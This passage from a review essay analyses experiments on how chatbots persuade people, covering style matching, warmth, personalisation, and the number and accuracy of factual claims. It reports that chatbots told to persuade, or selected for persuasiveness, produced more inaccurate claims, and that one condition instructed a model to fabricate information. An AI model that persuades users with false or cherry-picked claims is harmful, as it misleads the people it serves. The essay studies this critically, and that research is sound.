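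They also argue that length can't explain the whole pattern, because tailoring added the same number of words in both tones but made the assistant less persuasive only in the neutral one. This rules out a length effect that is the same in both tones. But readers may be more patient with long replies from a friendly assistant, so length could still be part of the explanation.

The additional words may also have made the arguments around them less persuasive. An analogy from cooking or football is irrelevant to whether a flood budget is too large, and people tend to give less weight to relevant information when it is mixed with irrelevant information. If that happened here, tailoring lowered the proportion of useful content in each reply without changing the arguments.

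The estimates of 7 points are also uncertain and may well be too high. They are only just statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that a sample of this size could reliably detect an effect of warmth or tailoring only if it was about 9.5 points or more.

The four versions did not detectably differ in their effect on the decision itself, perhaps because a few points of confidence are too little to change a yes-or-no decision. With each version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. It is unclear how much of this large reversal the assistant caused, because the study had no group without one. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget went on to approve it, so people did not just change their answers at random.

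### Copying the user's style

A score called language style matching measures how alike two speakers are in their use of small words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. For each type of word, researchers compare its share of one speaker's words (*p*) with its share of the other's (*q*):

match = 1 − |*p* − *q*| / (*p* + *q*)

If articles make up 6% of a user's words and 8% of a chatbot's, the match for articles is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. The overall score is the average across all types of word, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

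For *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) built a companion chatbot that tries to match its user's style. Before each reply, the software counts the small words in the user's last five messages with LIWC, a program that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories. It turns this profile into a plain English instruction, such as "Adopt a casual, friendly, and social tone in your response", and adds it to the model's standing instructions. The instruction can therefore change from one reply to the next.

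162 people chatted for ten minutes with either this chatbot or one with a fixed style, which the researchers had told to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". People found the fixed chatbot more satisfying, more personal and more humanlike. They also thought it adapted to them more, rating it 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.74 for the chatbot that did adapt.

Brandt and Wang call this a paradox and suggest that a chatbot seems incoherent when its style keeps changing. The pipeline could well have had this effect. Five ten-word messages contain only 50 words, so one extra article changes the share of articles by 2 percentage points, and a few such chance differences could change the instruction. But the researchers did not vary the chatbot's coherence, so their explanation is a guess.

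A simpler problem with the paradox is that, on average, the adaptive chatbot did not match its users' style significantly better than the fixed one. The match declined during conversations with the fixed chatbot and held up better with the adaptive one, but the difference was only about 0.006 per turn, or 0.06 over ten turns. An instruction to be casual doesn't specify how often a model should use articles. The experiment therefore compared a steady, friendly manner with a changeable one more than it compared matched and unmatched style. It did not measure opinions, and the content could also vary because people could chat about anything.

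*Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (Buckley McMahon, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, achieved a larger difference between conditions in how closely the chatbot matched participants' style, and also measured opinions. Twenty people, mostly students and peers, debated six topics with chatbots that argued against them. In three debates the chatbot imitated the participant's wording and sentence structure, and in the other three it avoided both. Opinions moved 5.7 points towards the chatbot's side when it imitated participants and 7.2 points when it did not.

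The apparent advantage of the mismatched style deserves little weight. With 20 people, the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.97). The two chatbots probably also made different arguments. The mismatched chatbot could play an analyst who focuses on evidence or a policy adviser who discusses effects on society, while the chatbot that imitated people had to reuse their words, which left it less room for its own arguments. Five participants moved away from the mismatched chatbot's position on average, and only one moved away from the imitating chatbot's, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

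### Friendly, direct, hopeful and gloomy chatbots

Larger studies of a chatbot's "personality" also have difficulty separating manner from substance. In *Mind the Style* (2026), Derner, Kučera and colleagues asked people to find an embassy on a map of an unfamiliar city. A friendly chatbot guided 155 of them and a direct one guided 157. Both gave directions for the same route, one step at a time. In the friendly group, 76% found the embassy, compared with 62% in the direct group.

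The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of warmth on how well people follow directions, because the friendly chatbot also wrote more words per turn, repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes remarked on nearby landmarks. The researchers meant these remarks to build rapport, but mentioning a landmark can also help someone who has lost their place on a map, as can repeating an instruction. Testing a warm chatbot that gave each instruction once, or a direct one that repeated instructions when needed, would have shown which feature mattered.

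The study also had 158 people read the directions step by step without a chatbot, and they did better than either chatbot group. In this task, the conversation itself seems to have hindered people. Since the map gave everyone plenty of help, this might not hold for a task where people depend on the chatbot for information.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of a chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Each of the 360 participants used one version for three minutes, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

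Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions. People gave slightly more to pessimistic chatbots than to optimistic ones, but the difference narrowly missed significance. Genç and colleagues suggest that people donated to relieve the bad mood caused by the pessimistic chatbots. These chatbots did lower people's mood, but the researchers did not test whether this led to donations, and the difference in donations may be due to chance.

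The chatbots' instructions changed what they said as well as their tone. Rational chatbots used statistics and research, while emotional ones told personal stories. Optimistic chatbots described successes, while pessimistic ones talked about loss and death and never mentioned hope. The researchers also told the chatbots to make up realistic data and stories to fit their role. If the pessimistic chatbots did raise more money, people may have been responding to the news that animals were dying rather than to the pessimistic tone.

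Participants did not always recognise the personality a chatbot was meant to have. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% recognised whether a chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% recognised whether it was authoritative or submissive. Among those who talked to an optimistic, submissive chatbot, fewer than one in four called it submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. Authority may therefore have had no effect on donations only because the authoritative and submissive versions sounded alike.

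Donating virtual money to an invented charity is also an easy choice because it costs participants nothing. These donations may not show how people would respond to a chatbot that asked for their own money or tried to change a political opinion.

### Who seems to be speaking

A label can change the apparent source of a message without changing its wording. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had a language model talk with 955 participants and argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each of them held. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief by similar amounts in both cases.

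This is good evidence that the effect of such conversations does not depend on people seeing AI as especially neutral or knowledgeable. It is weaker evidence that the source doesn't matter at all, because people may find an AI and a human expert about equally credible. The two sources in the Missouri experiment on exams differed much more in credibility. People who have just explained one of their beliefs probably also care about the topic, and according to the elaboration likelihood model, the source matters less when people care.

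The label may also have changed what people wrote, and so how the model replied. Since the results were similar, any differences in the conversations either had little effect or cancelled out. If half the participants saw each label, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, or 4.5 points if the standard deviation was 25. It may have missed a smaller difference.

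None of these experiments isolates the effect of length in a live conversation about a disputed question. *Just the Facts* tested a variation with a chatbot told to be concise, but such a chatbot can shorten its replies by dropping arguments, which changes their content as well as their length.

### Liking, trust and opinion

Some of the studies measured both what people thought of the chatbot and what they believed or did afterwards. Changes in people's opinion of the chatbot often did not match changes in their beliefs or behavior.

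| Comparison | Liking or trust | Belief or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or tailored assistant, compared with the plain one (Yazan and colleagues) | No significant change in trust | Smaller shift away from the experts, similar decisions |
| Pessimistic chatbot, compared with the optimistic one (Genç and colleagues) | Less trustworthy and less competent | Slightly larger donations (not significant) |
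| Friendly chatbot, compared with the direct one (Derner and colleagues) | More satisfying | More people found the embassy, opinions not measured |
| Imitating chatbot, compared with the mismatched one (Buckley McMahon) | Slightly more trusted (not significant) | Slightly smaller shift in opinion (not significant) |

The donation study shows how misleading it can be to infer influence from trust. Across all participants, each additional point of trust in the chatbot went with a donation about €0.97 higher, and each point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Pessimistic chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on competence. If trust and competence caused donations at these rates, pessimism should have reduced the average donation by

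0.22 · €0.97 + 0.37 · €0.92 ≈ €0.55

Donations were slightly higher instead. The pessimistic chatbots' sad content may have increased donations enough to offset the effect of lower trust. Or trust may not cause donations, since people who are generous or fond of animals may both give more and think better of a chatbot that asks them to. People also rated the chatbot after deciding how much to give, so they may have adjusted their opinion of it to fit the decision.

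Satisfaction did not track performance in the map task either. People who often used chatbots were more satisfied with the conversation than those who rarely did, but they were less likely to find the embassy. Finding it made no significant difference to satisfaction, although participants never learned whether their answer was right. A developer who tested the two chatbots on satisfaction alone would have chosen the friendly one and missed that plain written directions worked better.

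The flood study measured two kinds of trust in the assistant. People who considered it competent moved further from the experts, while those who felt more comfortable relying on it moved less far, after controlling for perceived competence. Averaging the two would have hidden both relationships. But here too people rated the assistant after making their decision, and neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed either kind of trust, so trust cannot account for the difference between the versions.

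Liking a chatbot's style could still affect a user's opinions over time, which a study of a single conversation cannot detect. A user who enjoys the style may come back every day and see far more of the chatbot's arguments than a user who finds it dull, even if each argument is equally persuasive to both.

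## Experiments that change the facts a chatbot offers

Two large projects varied what chatbots argued, not just how they sounded. In one, Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked to a chatbot that argued against it, with or without evidence. In the other, British adults talked to chatbots that argued for a position on a public issue, some with a handful of factual claims and others with more than twenty. In both projects, chatbots persuaded people more when they offered facts, but many of the factual claims in the British conversations were wrong.

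### A chatbot without evidence

*Just the Facts* begins with an experiment on 1,290 people in eight groups. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4. Costello and colleagues gave the standard chatbot the participant's own reasons and told it to talk them out of the theory. In four groups the chatbot had the same instructions, but the researchers changed how they measured belief or what they told participants about the conversation beforehand. In the remaining three groups they changed the chatbot's instructions:

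| Chatbot | Instruction | Claims per conversation | Specific facts among them | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Persuade, responding to the person's reasons | 26.2 | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | Describe the evidence accurately, with no request to persuade | 33.2 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Concise | Persuade in replies as short as possible | 17.7 | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| No Facts | Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 7.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

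A language model extracted the claims from the chatbots' messages, and a second model sorted them. "Specific facts" are concrete, checkable statements, for example, that the flag on the moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. The other claims include definitions, general remarks and background.

Only the No Facts chatbot lowered belief clearly less than the standard one. The difference was 7.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4) after adjusting for people's first ratings. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after talking to the standard chatbot, compared with 5.7% after talking to the No Facts one. Some of the 3.8-point fall in the No Facts group probably had nothing to do with the conversation, since belief also fell slightly in the control group of the second experiment.

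In the "No Facts" condition, the researchers barred the chatbot from using counterarguments, critical thinking and alternative explanations, as well as facts. For example, it could not point out that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for fifty years, which is more reasoning than fact. The experiment therefore shows that evidence and reasoning together were necessary for most of the effect, but not how much either would achieve alone.

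The No Facts chatbot still told people that their theory was false. It appealed to empathy in 91% of its first messages, for example by asking the person to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. It cited a credible source in 2% of first messages, compared with 80% for the standard chatbot. People who have just set out their evidence may find such a reply evasive, and their irritation could explain part of the difference between the two chatbots' effects.

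A lack of warmth does not explain why the No Facts chatbot changed beliefs so little. When GPT-4o rated the chatbots' first messages, the No Facts chatbot scored as high as the standard one on building rapport. The Just-the-Facts chatbot scored 1.4 standard deviations lower than the standard one on rapport, yet it changed beliefs about as much. However, the groups were too small to rule out that warmth contributed a few points.

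The researchers also compared individual conversations. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a chatbot's score for rebutting the person's claims was associated with an additional 4.9-point drop in belief. For citing sources and experts, the additional drop was 3.2 points. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear relationship with belief change. These are correlations, subject to the limits of mediation analysis described earlier.

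Among conversations with the same instructions, first messages with more claims scored slightly lower on rebuttal (a correlation of −0.14), so a high rebuttal score did not simply reflect a large number of claims. A message that lists ten facts may still fail to address someone's argument, which one well-chosen fact could answer.

Participants gave a similar account. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, logic and how well the reply addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned trust in the AI. But people explaining why they changed their minds tend to name a respectable reason, and they may not know whether the chatbot's manner helped persuade them.

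### Half the words, two thirds of the claims

The Concise chatbot comes closest to a test of elaborateness. It wrote an average of 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 for the standard chatbot, and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, which raised the number of claims per hundred words from 2.1 to 3.0. Most of what it left out was social, since its rapport score was 1.1 standard deviations lower than the standard chatbot's and its rebuttal score was only 0.35 lower.

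The shorter conversations lowered belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the standard ones, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. This suggests that the missing words and claims had added little to the effect, unless having fewer claims weakened it and brevity strengthened it.

The researchers told the chatbot to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive", an instruction that favored keeping its best arguments. A user who picks a concise style in a chatbot's settings doesn't ask it to be persuasive, so the result may not carry over.

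A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, compared a full conversation with a single tailored message. The conversations averaged 42.6 claims and the messages 18.8, but the messages had an estimated 79% of the conversations' effect. Of the people who started above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it after the conversation, 16.8% after the message and 1.5% in the control group.

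The conversation also lowered belief more among people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues pooled the second experiment with two earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 people. The conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with low trust in AI (one standard deviation below the average) and by 17.4 points among those with high trust. The researchers conclude that trust helps but is not necessary. Trust probably matters because people can check few of a chatbot's claims during a conversation, so the effect of the facts depends partly on whether people believe the chatbot.

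### Eight ways to argue about policy

Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion on political issues in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They tested 19 language models on 707 issue positions, chosen to balance left and right. In total, 42,357 different people took part. The usual figure of 76,977 participants includes people more than once if they took part in more than one experiment.

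Participants rated their agreement with three statements about an issue, explained their view in writing, talked to a chatbot for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. The chatbot argued for an assigned position. Its instructions, assigned at random, described one of eight approaches:

| Prompt | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence |
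| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing |
| Storytelling | Use personal experiences and narratives |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely among all of the above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, by any method |

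The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with the control group. The basic prompt moved them by 8.3 points, so asking the chatbots for facts made them 27% more persuasive. The second-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

These results don't show that listening or moral appeals are poor ways to persuade people in general. The researchers point out that such methods may work better for humans than for machines, for instance because people see AI as less empathetic. Deep canvassing also spends the first part of a conversation on questions, which leaves fewer turns for argument in a chat that averages seven turns.

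The information prompt increased persuasion significantly more in GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The number of claims showed the same pattern. With the information prompt, the March version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. How many facts a model supplies, and which ones, therefore depends on the model as well as the instruction. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and the 27% is an average that may not apply to any particular model released since.

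The March version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the other version in a direct comparison, although the two are thought to be equal in size and to differ only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power for the initial training would add only 1.6 points. Information about the individual user added less than half a point on average (see the next section).

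### What one more claim is worth

Hackenburg and colleagues compared information density with final opinions across the eight prompts and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

The researchers also estimated that information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all their randomised conditions, which combined models, prompts, training methods and personalisation. Among models that companies had trained for public use, the figure was 75%. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot, not why one person changed their mind and another did not.

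The figure of 0.30 would be the causal effect of a claim only if the prompts differed in nothing else that affects persuasion. One way to check is to see whether it predicts the results of other changes. In the second experiment, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, an open model wrote at least twelve candidate replies and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output and made them 2.3 points more persuasive. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would explain only

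1.15 · 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

or about 15% of the gain. The selection must mostly have picked up something else, perhaps better-aimed facts or more appealing wording. In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o.

The figure of 0.30 points per claim predicts persuasion better when the number of claims differs greatly. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the chatbot's model, prompt and training. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and contained 22.5 claims instead of 5.6. At 0.30 points each, the 16.9 additional claims would account for 5.1 of the 6.5 additional points. The number of claims therefore seems to matter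 considerably, but two replies with the same number can still differ widely in persuasiveness.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 fact-checkable claims from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers on the same 198 messages.

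Some of the most persuasive combinations were much less accurate. The table shows the share of claims that the fact-checking model rated as accurate.

| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The two rows for GPT-4.5 differ by about as much as the prompts do, so the exact accuracy levels are uncertain. But accuracy fell with the information prompt in all three rows. It also fell by about 12.5 percentage points from the August version of GPT-4o to the March version, while persuasiveness rose. Selecting the most persuasive replies from the open models lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

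The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one false claim. The 500 conversations picked for maximum persuasion averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, or nearly seven false claims. A model that has to produce more than twenty supporting claims in nine minutes may run out of claims it can make accurately, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

Researchers tested whether the false claims helped to persuade people or were just a by-product. In one group, they told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase significantly (the estimate was 0.7 points lower). If the instruction barely changed how often the chatbot misled people, though, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of misleading them.

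The researchers also compared all their conditions and found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. They read this as a sign that false claims were a by-product, and it does suggest that replacing true claims with false ones doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive. The result is less reassuring for users, because an invented statistic may still persuade them as much as a true one.

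### Was the concise group large enough?

The two projects seem to disagree about how much the number of claims matters. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, the Concise chatbot's 8.5 missing claims should have cost it

8.5 · 0.30 ≈ 2.6 points

of persuasion. Costello and colleagues found no loss, but their experiment was too small to detect one of this size reliably. The comparison between the 137 people in the Concise group and the 333 in the standard group had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 6.8 points. For a true loss of 2.6 points, the chance was about 18%. Reaching 80% would have taken roughly seven times as many people, or almost 1,000 in the Concise group and 2,400 in the standard one.

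However, the estimate was in the opposite direction, and the 95% interval narrowly excludes a loss of 2.6 points. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the experiment included several comparisons and one of them could easily be this far off by chance.

The same calculation is possible for the other changes in *Just the Facts*. Positive numbers mean that the version named first was more persuasive.

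| Comparison | Difference in claims | Expected at 0.30 points per claim | Found (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Facts and standard | −19.1 | −5.7 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Concise and standard | −8.5 | −2.6 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Just-the-Facts and standard | +7.0 | +2.1 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Single message and full conversation | −23.8 | −7.1 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |

The single message is the most informative case because its groups were the largest. It contained 24 fewer claims than the conversation and gave people no chance to reply, yet its effect was smaller by less than half the amount expected from the missing claims alone. At the lowest plausible value from the British experiments, 0.23 points per claim, the expected loss is 5.5 points, which is only just consistent with the data.

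Diminishing returns could explain all four rows. Going from almost no specific facts to several made a large difference, while going from 19 claims to 43 made a small one. The average British conversation had only 5.6 claims, so most participants were at the low end of the range, where another claim may count for more. This is a guess, because the No Facts chatbot differed from the others in much more than its number of claims.

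The counts are also not fully comparable. The British researchers counted fact-checkable claims, while the American count includes many statements that provide little evidence either way, such as that President Kennedy and Lee Harvey Oswald were taken to the same hospital. If only specific facts matter, the expected loss from the 4.6 that the Concise chatbot left out is 1.4 points, which is compatible with the result.

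### Conspiracy theories and policy views

The beliefs also differ in how much a single fact can change them. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and one good piece of evidence can undermine it. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave may only need to learn that a rod held the flag out. No single fact settles whether buses should be free. Figures on ridership, lost income and boarding times are all relevant, but people can accept all of them and still disagree about what the city should pay for. Additional claims may therefore keep making a chatbot more persuasive on policy after they have stopped helping against a conspiracy theory.

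Participants' initial opinions also differed between the studies. The Americans rated their belief in their theory at about 81 out of 100 on average before the conversation, so it had plenty of room to fall. The British researchers chose their first ten issues for moderate support, so that opinions could move either way. The American chatbots always argued against a theory that the participant believed, while the British ones argued for assigned positions that many participants already shared. Among British participants who disagreed with the chatbot at the start, the average effect was 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 overall. A one-point change in one study may therefore not be equivalent to a one-point change in the other.

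The effects also lasted for different lengths of time. One month after the first British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Costello and colleagues report that in their original experiments on conspiracy theories, the effect had not changed substantially after two months. Learning why a theory is wrong may change a belief permanently, while a list of reasons for a policy may be forgotten or countered by opposing reasons. But the two follow-ups used different models, issues and participants, so the type of belief is only one possible explanation.

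Despite these differences, evidence persuaded people more than stories or appeals to feeling in both projects. Costello and colleagues also cite experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which AI canvassers were far less persuasive when they could not use factual claims. But the number of points per claim does not seem to carry over from one kind of belief to another.

### Giving some users more than others

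Suppose a chatbot argues for free buses and adapts the length of its replies to the user. It makes 20 claims to a talkative person and 8 to a terse one. At 0.30 points per claim, the talkative person would end up 3.6 points more favourable than the terse one, only because of how they write. The difference would be smaller if additional claims started to have less effect early on.

An assistant that expanded both sides equally would avoid this shift, as long as opposing claims are as effective as supporting ones. In the earlier example of lopsided expansion, one user heard four arguments for a claim and one against, and another heard the reverse. If each argument counts as one claim, the net difference of three claims would move the first user up by 0.9 points and the second down by 0.9. They would end up 1.8 points further apart after one short conversation each, even though the system favoured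 neither side overall.

This is only an extrapolation, because the chatbots in both projects argued for one side. The researchers also assigned the instructions at random, so the length of the answers did not depend on the style or length of the user's questions.

The Concise chatbot's result suggests that the choice of claims matters more than their number. If so, even counting the claims would not show whether a shorter answer left out something important.

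Receiving more claims does not always make a user better informed. With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 38% were inaccurate, or at least nine false statements. With other prompts, it made fewer than ten claims, of which 22% were inaccurate, or about two false statements. The information prompt also produced more true claims, but users had no easy way to tell them from the false ones.

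### Whether persuasion by facts is harmless

In these experiments, facts changed minds more than flattery or emotional appeals did, but chatbots may still manipulate people. The British experiments give reason to doubt that the facts were true, that they were fairly chosen, and that people were responding to what they showed.

Roughly one claim in five was inaccurate overall, and nearly one in three in the conversations picked for maximum persuasion. A person who reasons carefully from false premises still reaches a badly founded conclusion. Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable, since the person's reasoning may be sound. But using false claims to persuade fails the Google DeepMind study's test for rational persuasion, because false evidence does not hold up when the person examines it. The deception can also be unintended: the model that picked the most persuasive replies was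 trained only to predict changes of opinion, and accuracy fell as a side effect.

The chatbot also chose its facts unfairly because its task was to win the argument, so even a conversation without errors would have left out the best objections.

The third condition is the hardest to check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of claims and also with participants' ratings of how much they had learned. This would be expected if participants weighed the evidence. But the number of claims may also work as a cue, as length may have done in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, and could then persuade people who had not thought about the claims themselves.

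The conspiracy experiments are more reassuring on this point. The Just-the-Facts chatbot, which had to describe the state of the evidence and had no instruction to persuade, worked as well as the standard one, as far as the comparison could show. In data from one of the original experiments, the effect was also 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation higher that people scored on a questionnaire about revising beliefs in the light of evidence. They filled it in about twelve days after the conversation, so changing their minds could have influenced their answers, although the treatment and control groups had similar scores.

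The chatbot in these experiments always argued against the conspiracy theory, so people who weigh evidence well and people who accept any confident series of claims would both have come to believe the theory less. To tell the two groups apart, researchers could write the claims in advance and vary their number and truth independently, while keeping length and tone the same. If ten false claims changed people's beliefs as much as ten true ones, the claims would be persuading people without making them better informed.

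## Experiments that fit the message or the stance to the user

A chatbot that knows a user's age, job or politics could tailor its message by picking the facts most likely to convince that person. In experiments, tailored messages have been little or no more persuasive than equally careful untailored ones. A chatbot can also fit its stance to the user by agreeing with them. This may make people surer of the view they already held, an effect many studies don't measure.

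### When tailoring can help

Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose half of a city's residents are shopkeepers and half are parents, and a chatbot can give each resident one argument for free buses. The table shows how many points each argument would move each group.

| Argument | Shopkeepers | Parents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free buses bring customers into the centre | 4 | 2 | 3 |
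| Teenagers can get home without a lift | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

A chatbot that gives everyone the argument about teenagers moves opinions by 3.5 points on average. One that gives each group the argument it finds more persuasive moves them by 4, so tailoring adds half a point. But researchers will report a gain of 1.5 points if they compare the tailored chatbot with one that gives each group the weaker argument, because that chatbot moves opinions by only 2.5.

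The chatbot also has to guess correctly what will convince each person. If it picks the wrong argument for a third of the people in each group, its average effect falls to 3.5 points, which is no better than giving everyone the argument about teenagers.

### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) provided early evidence in favour of tailoring. The researchers used AI to write messages for people with a particular personality or political ideology. In one experiment, participants rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages fitted their ideology. For each standard deviation that people were more liberal, they were willing to give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones. The experiment compared messages aimed at opposite groups,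 so it doesn't show that a matched message would persuade better than a good general one. Rating a message as persuasive also doesn't mean that it changed the person's opinion.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made both comparisons with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each person a message of about 200 words in favour of one of four policy positions. Some messages used one to nine correct details about the person, such as their age, religion or party, while others used incorrect details or none. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved opinions compared with no message.

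| Issue | Correct details | Incorrect details | No details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On NATO, messages based on correct details were 4.7 points more persuasive than those based on incorrect ones, but 2.8 points less persuasive than the generic message. Both differences were significant, so two studies of the same messages could have reached opposite conclusions about tailoring if each had made only one of these comparisons. Averaged across the four issues, neither difference was significant. Messages based on nine details were no more persuasive than messages based on one.

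Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or treated everyone in a group alike and so written messages that put people off. Other researchers warned against reading too much into the result, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

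In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with two new topics, immigration and teachers' political views in the classroom. Each study had just over 1,800 participants, and GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one based on their age, religion, income, occupation, party and other details. Both kinds of message moved attitudes by a few points, with no significant difference between them. The researchers estimate that they would have detected a difference of about 2 points, so this kind of tailoring is unlikely to add a large benefit, but it could still add half a point.

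Argyle and colleagues also checked what tailoring had changed. A language model summarized the main argument of each message in one sentence, and software then mapped the messages and summaries by similarity of meaning. The full texts of tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, but their summaries overlapped. The researchers conclude that the messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. This check is coarse because a one-sentence summary leaves out supporting points. For example, "Free buses are good for the city" could summarize both a message about customers and one about teenagers.

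### Debating GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger effect. They had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to choose arguments more likely to persuade that person.

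GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with human debaters who had no data. This figure combines the effect of facing GPT-4 with the effect of the data. GPT-4 without personal data also did better than the human debaters, by 21.9%, although that difference was not significant. The effect of the data alone is the ratio of the two:

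1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

Personal data therefore raised the odds by about 49%. The paper originally reported this difference as significant (*p* = 0.04) because of a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers give a *p*-value of 0.07 and a 95% interval from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, and accept that this comparison can't establish an advantage for personalisation.

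A rise in odds also sounds larger than the same effect in percentage points. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The table shows how 48.7% higher odds would change the share of people who end up above a given level of agreement.

| Share without personal data | Share with personal data | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 2 points |
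| 20% | 27% | 7 points |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points |

If the share without personal data is 50%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of almost 20. With 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 standard deviations or more. The results are therefore compatible with both a large benefit from personal data and no benefit.

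The debate format makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. Participants had to argue for a randomly assigned side, and every group moved towards the side they were defending except those who faced GPT-4 with personal data about them. GPT-4's advantage over human debaters may therefore come partly from preventing this shift rather than from winning people over.

If the personal data did help, it probably did so by changing the content of GPT-4's messages. The messages were about equally long, readable and emotional in tone with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 brought up.

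### A small gain in a large study

The most precise estimate comes from the British experiments on political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using information about a participant:

- They added the person's initial opinion, and the reasons they had written for it, to the chatbot's instructions.
- They trained models further on conversations that came with this information and nine personal details, such as age and party.
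- They gave the same information to the scoring model that picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

Together, these methods made the chatbots 0.43 points more persuasive (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), compared with an effect of 8.5 points without personalisation. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. A study would need about 19,000 people per group to detect a gain of 0.43 points, using the sample-size formula given earlier and assuming a standard deviation of 15 points. The studies by Salvi, Argyle and their colleagues were far too small to confirm or rule out a gain of that size.

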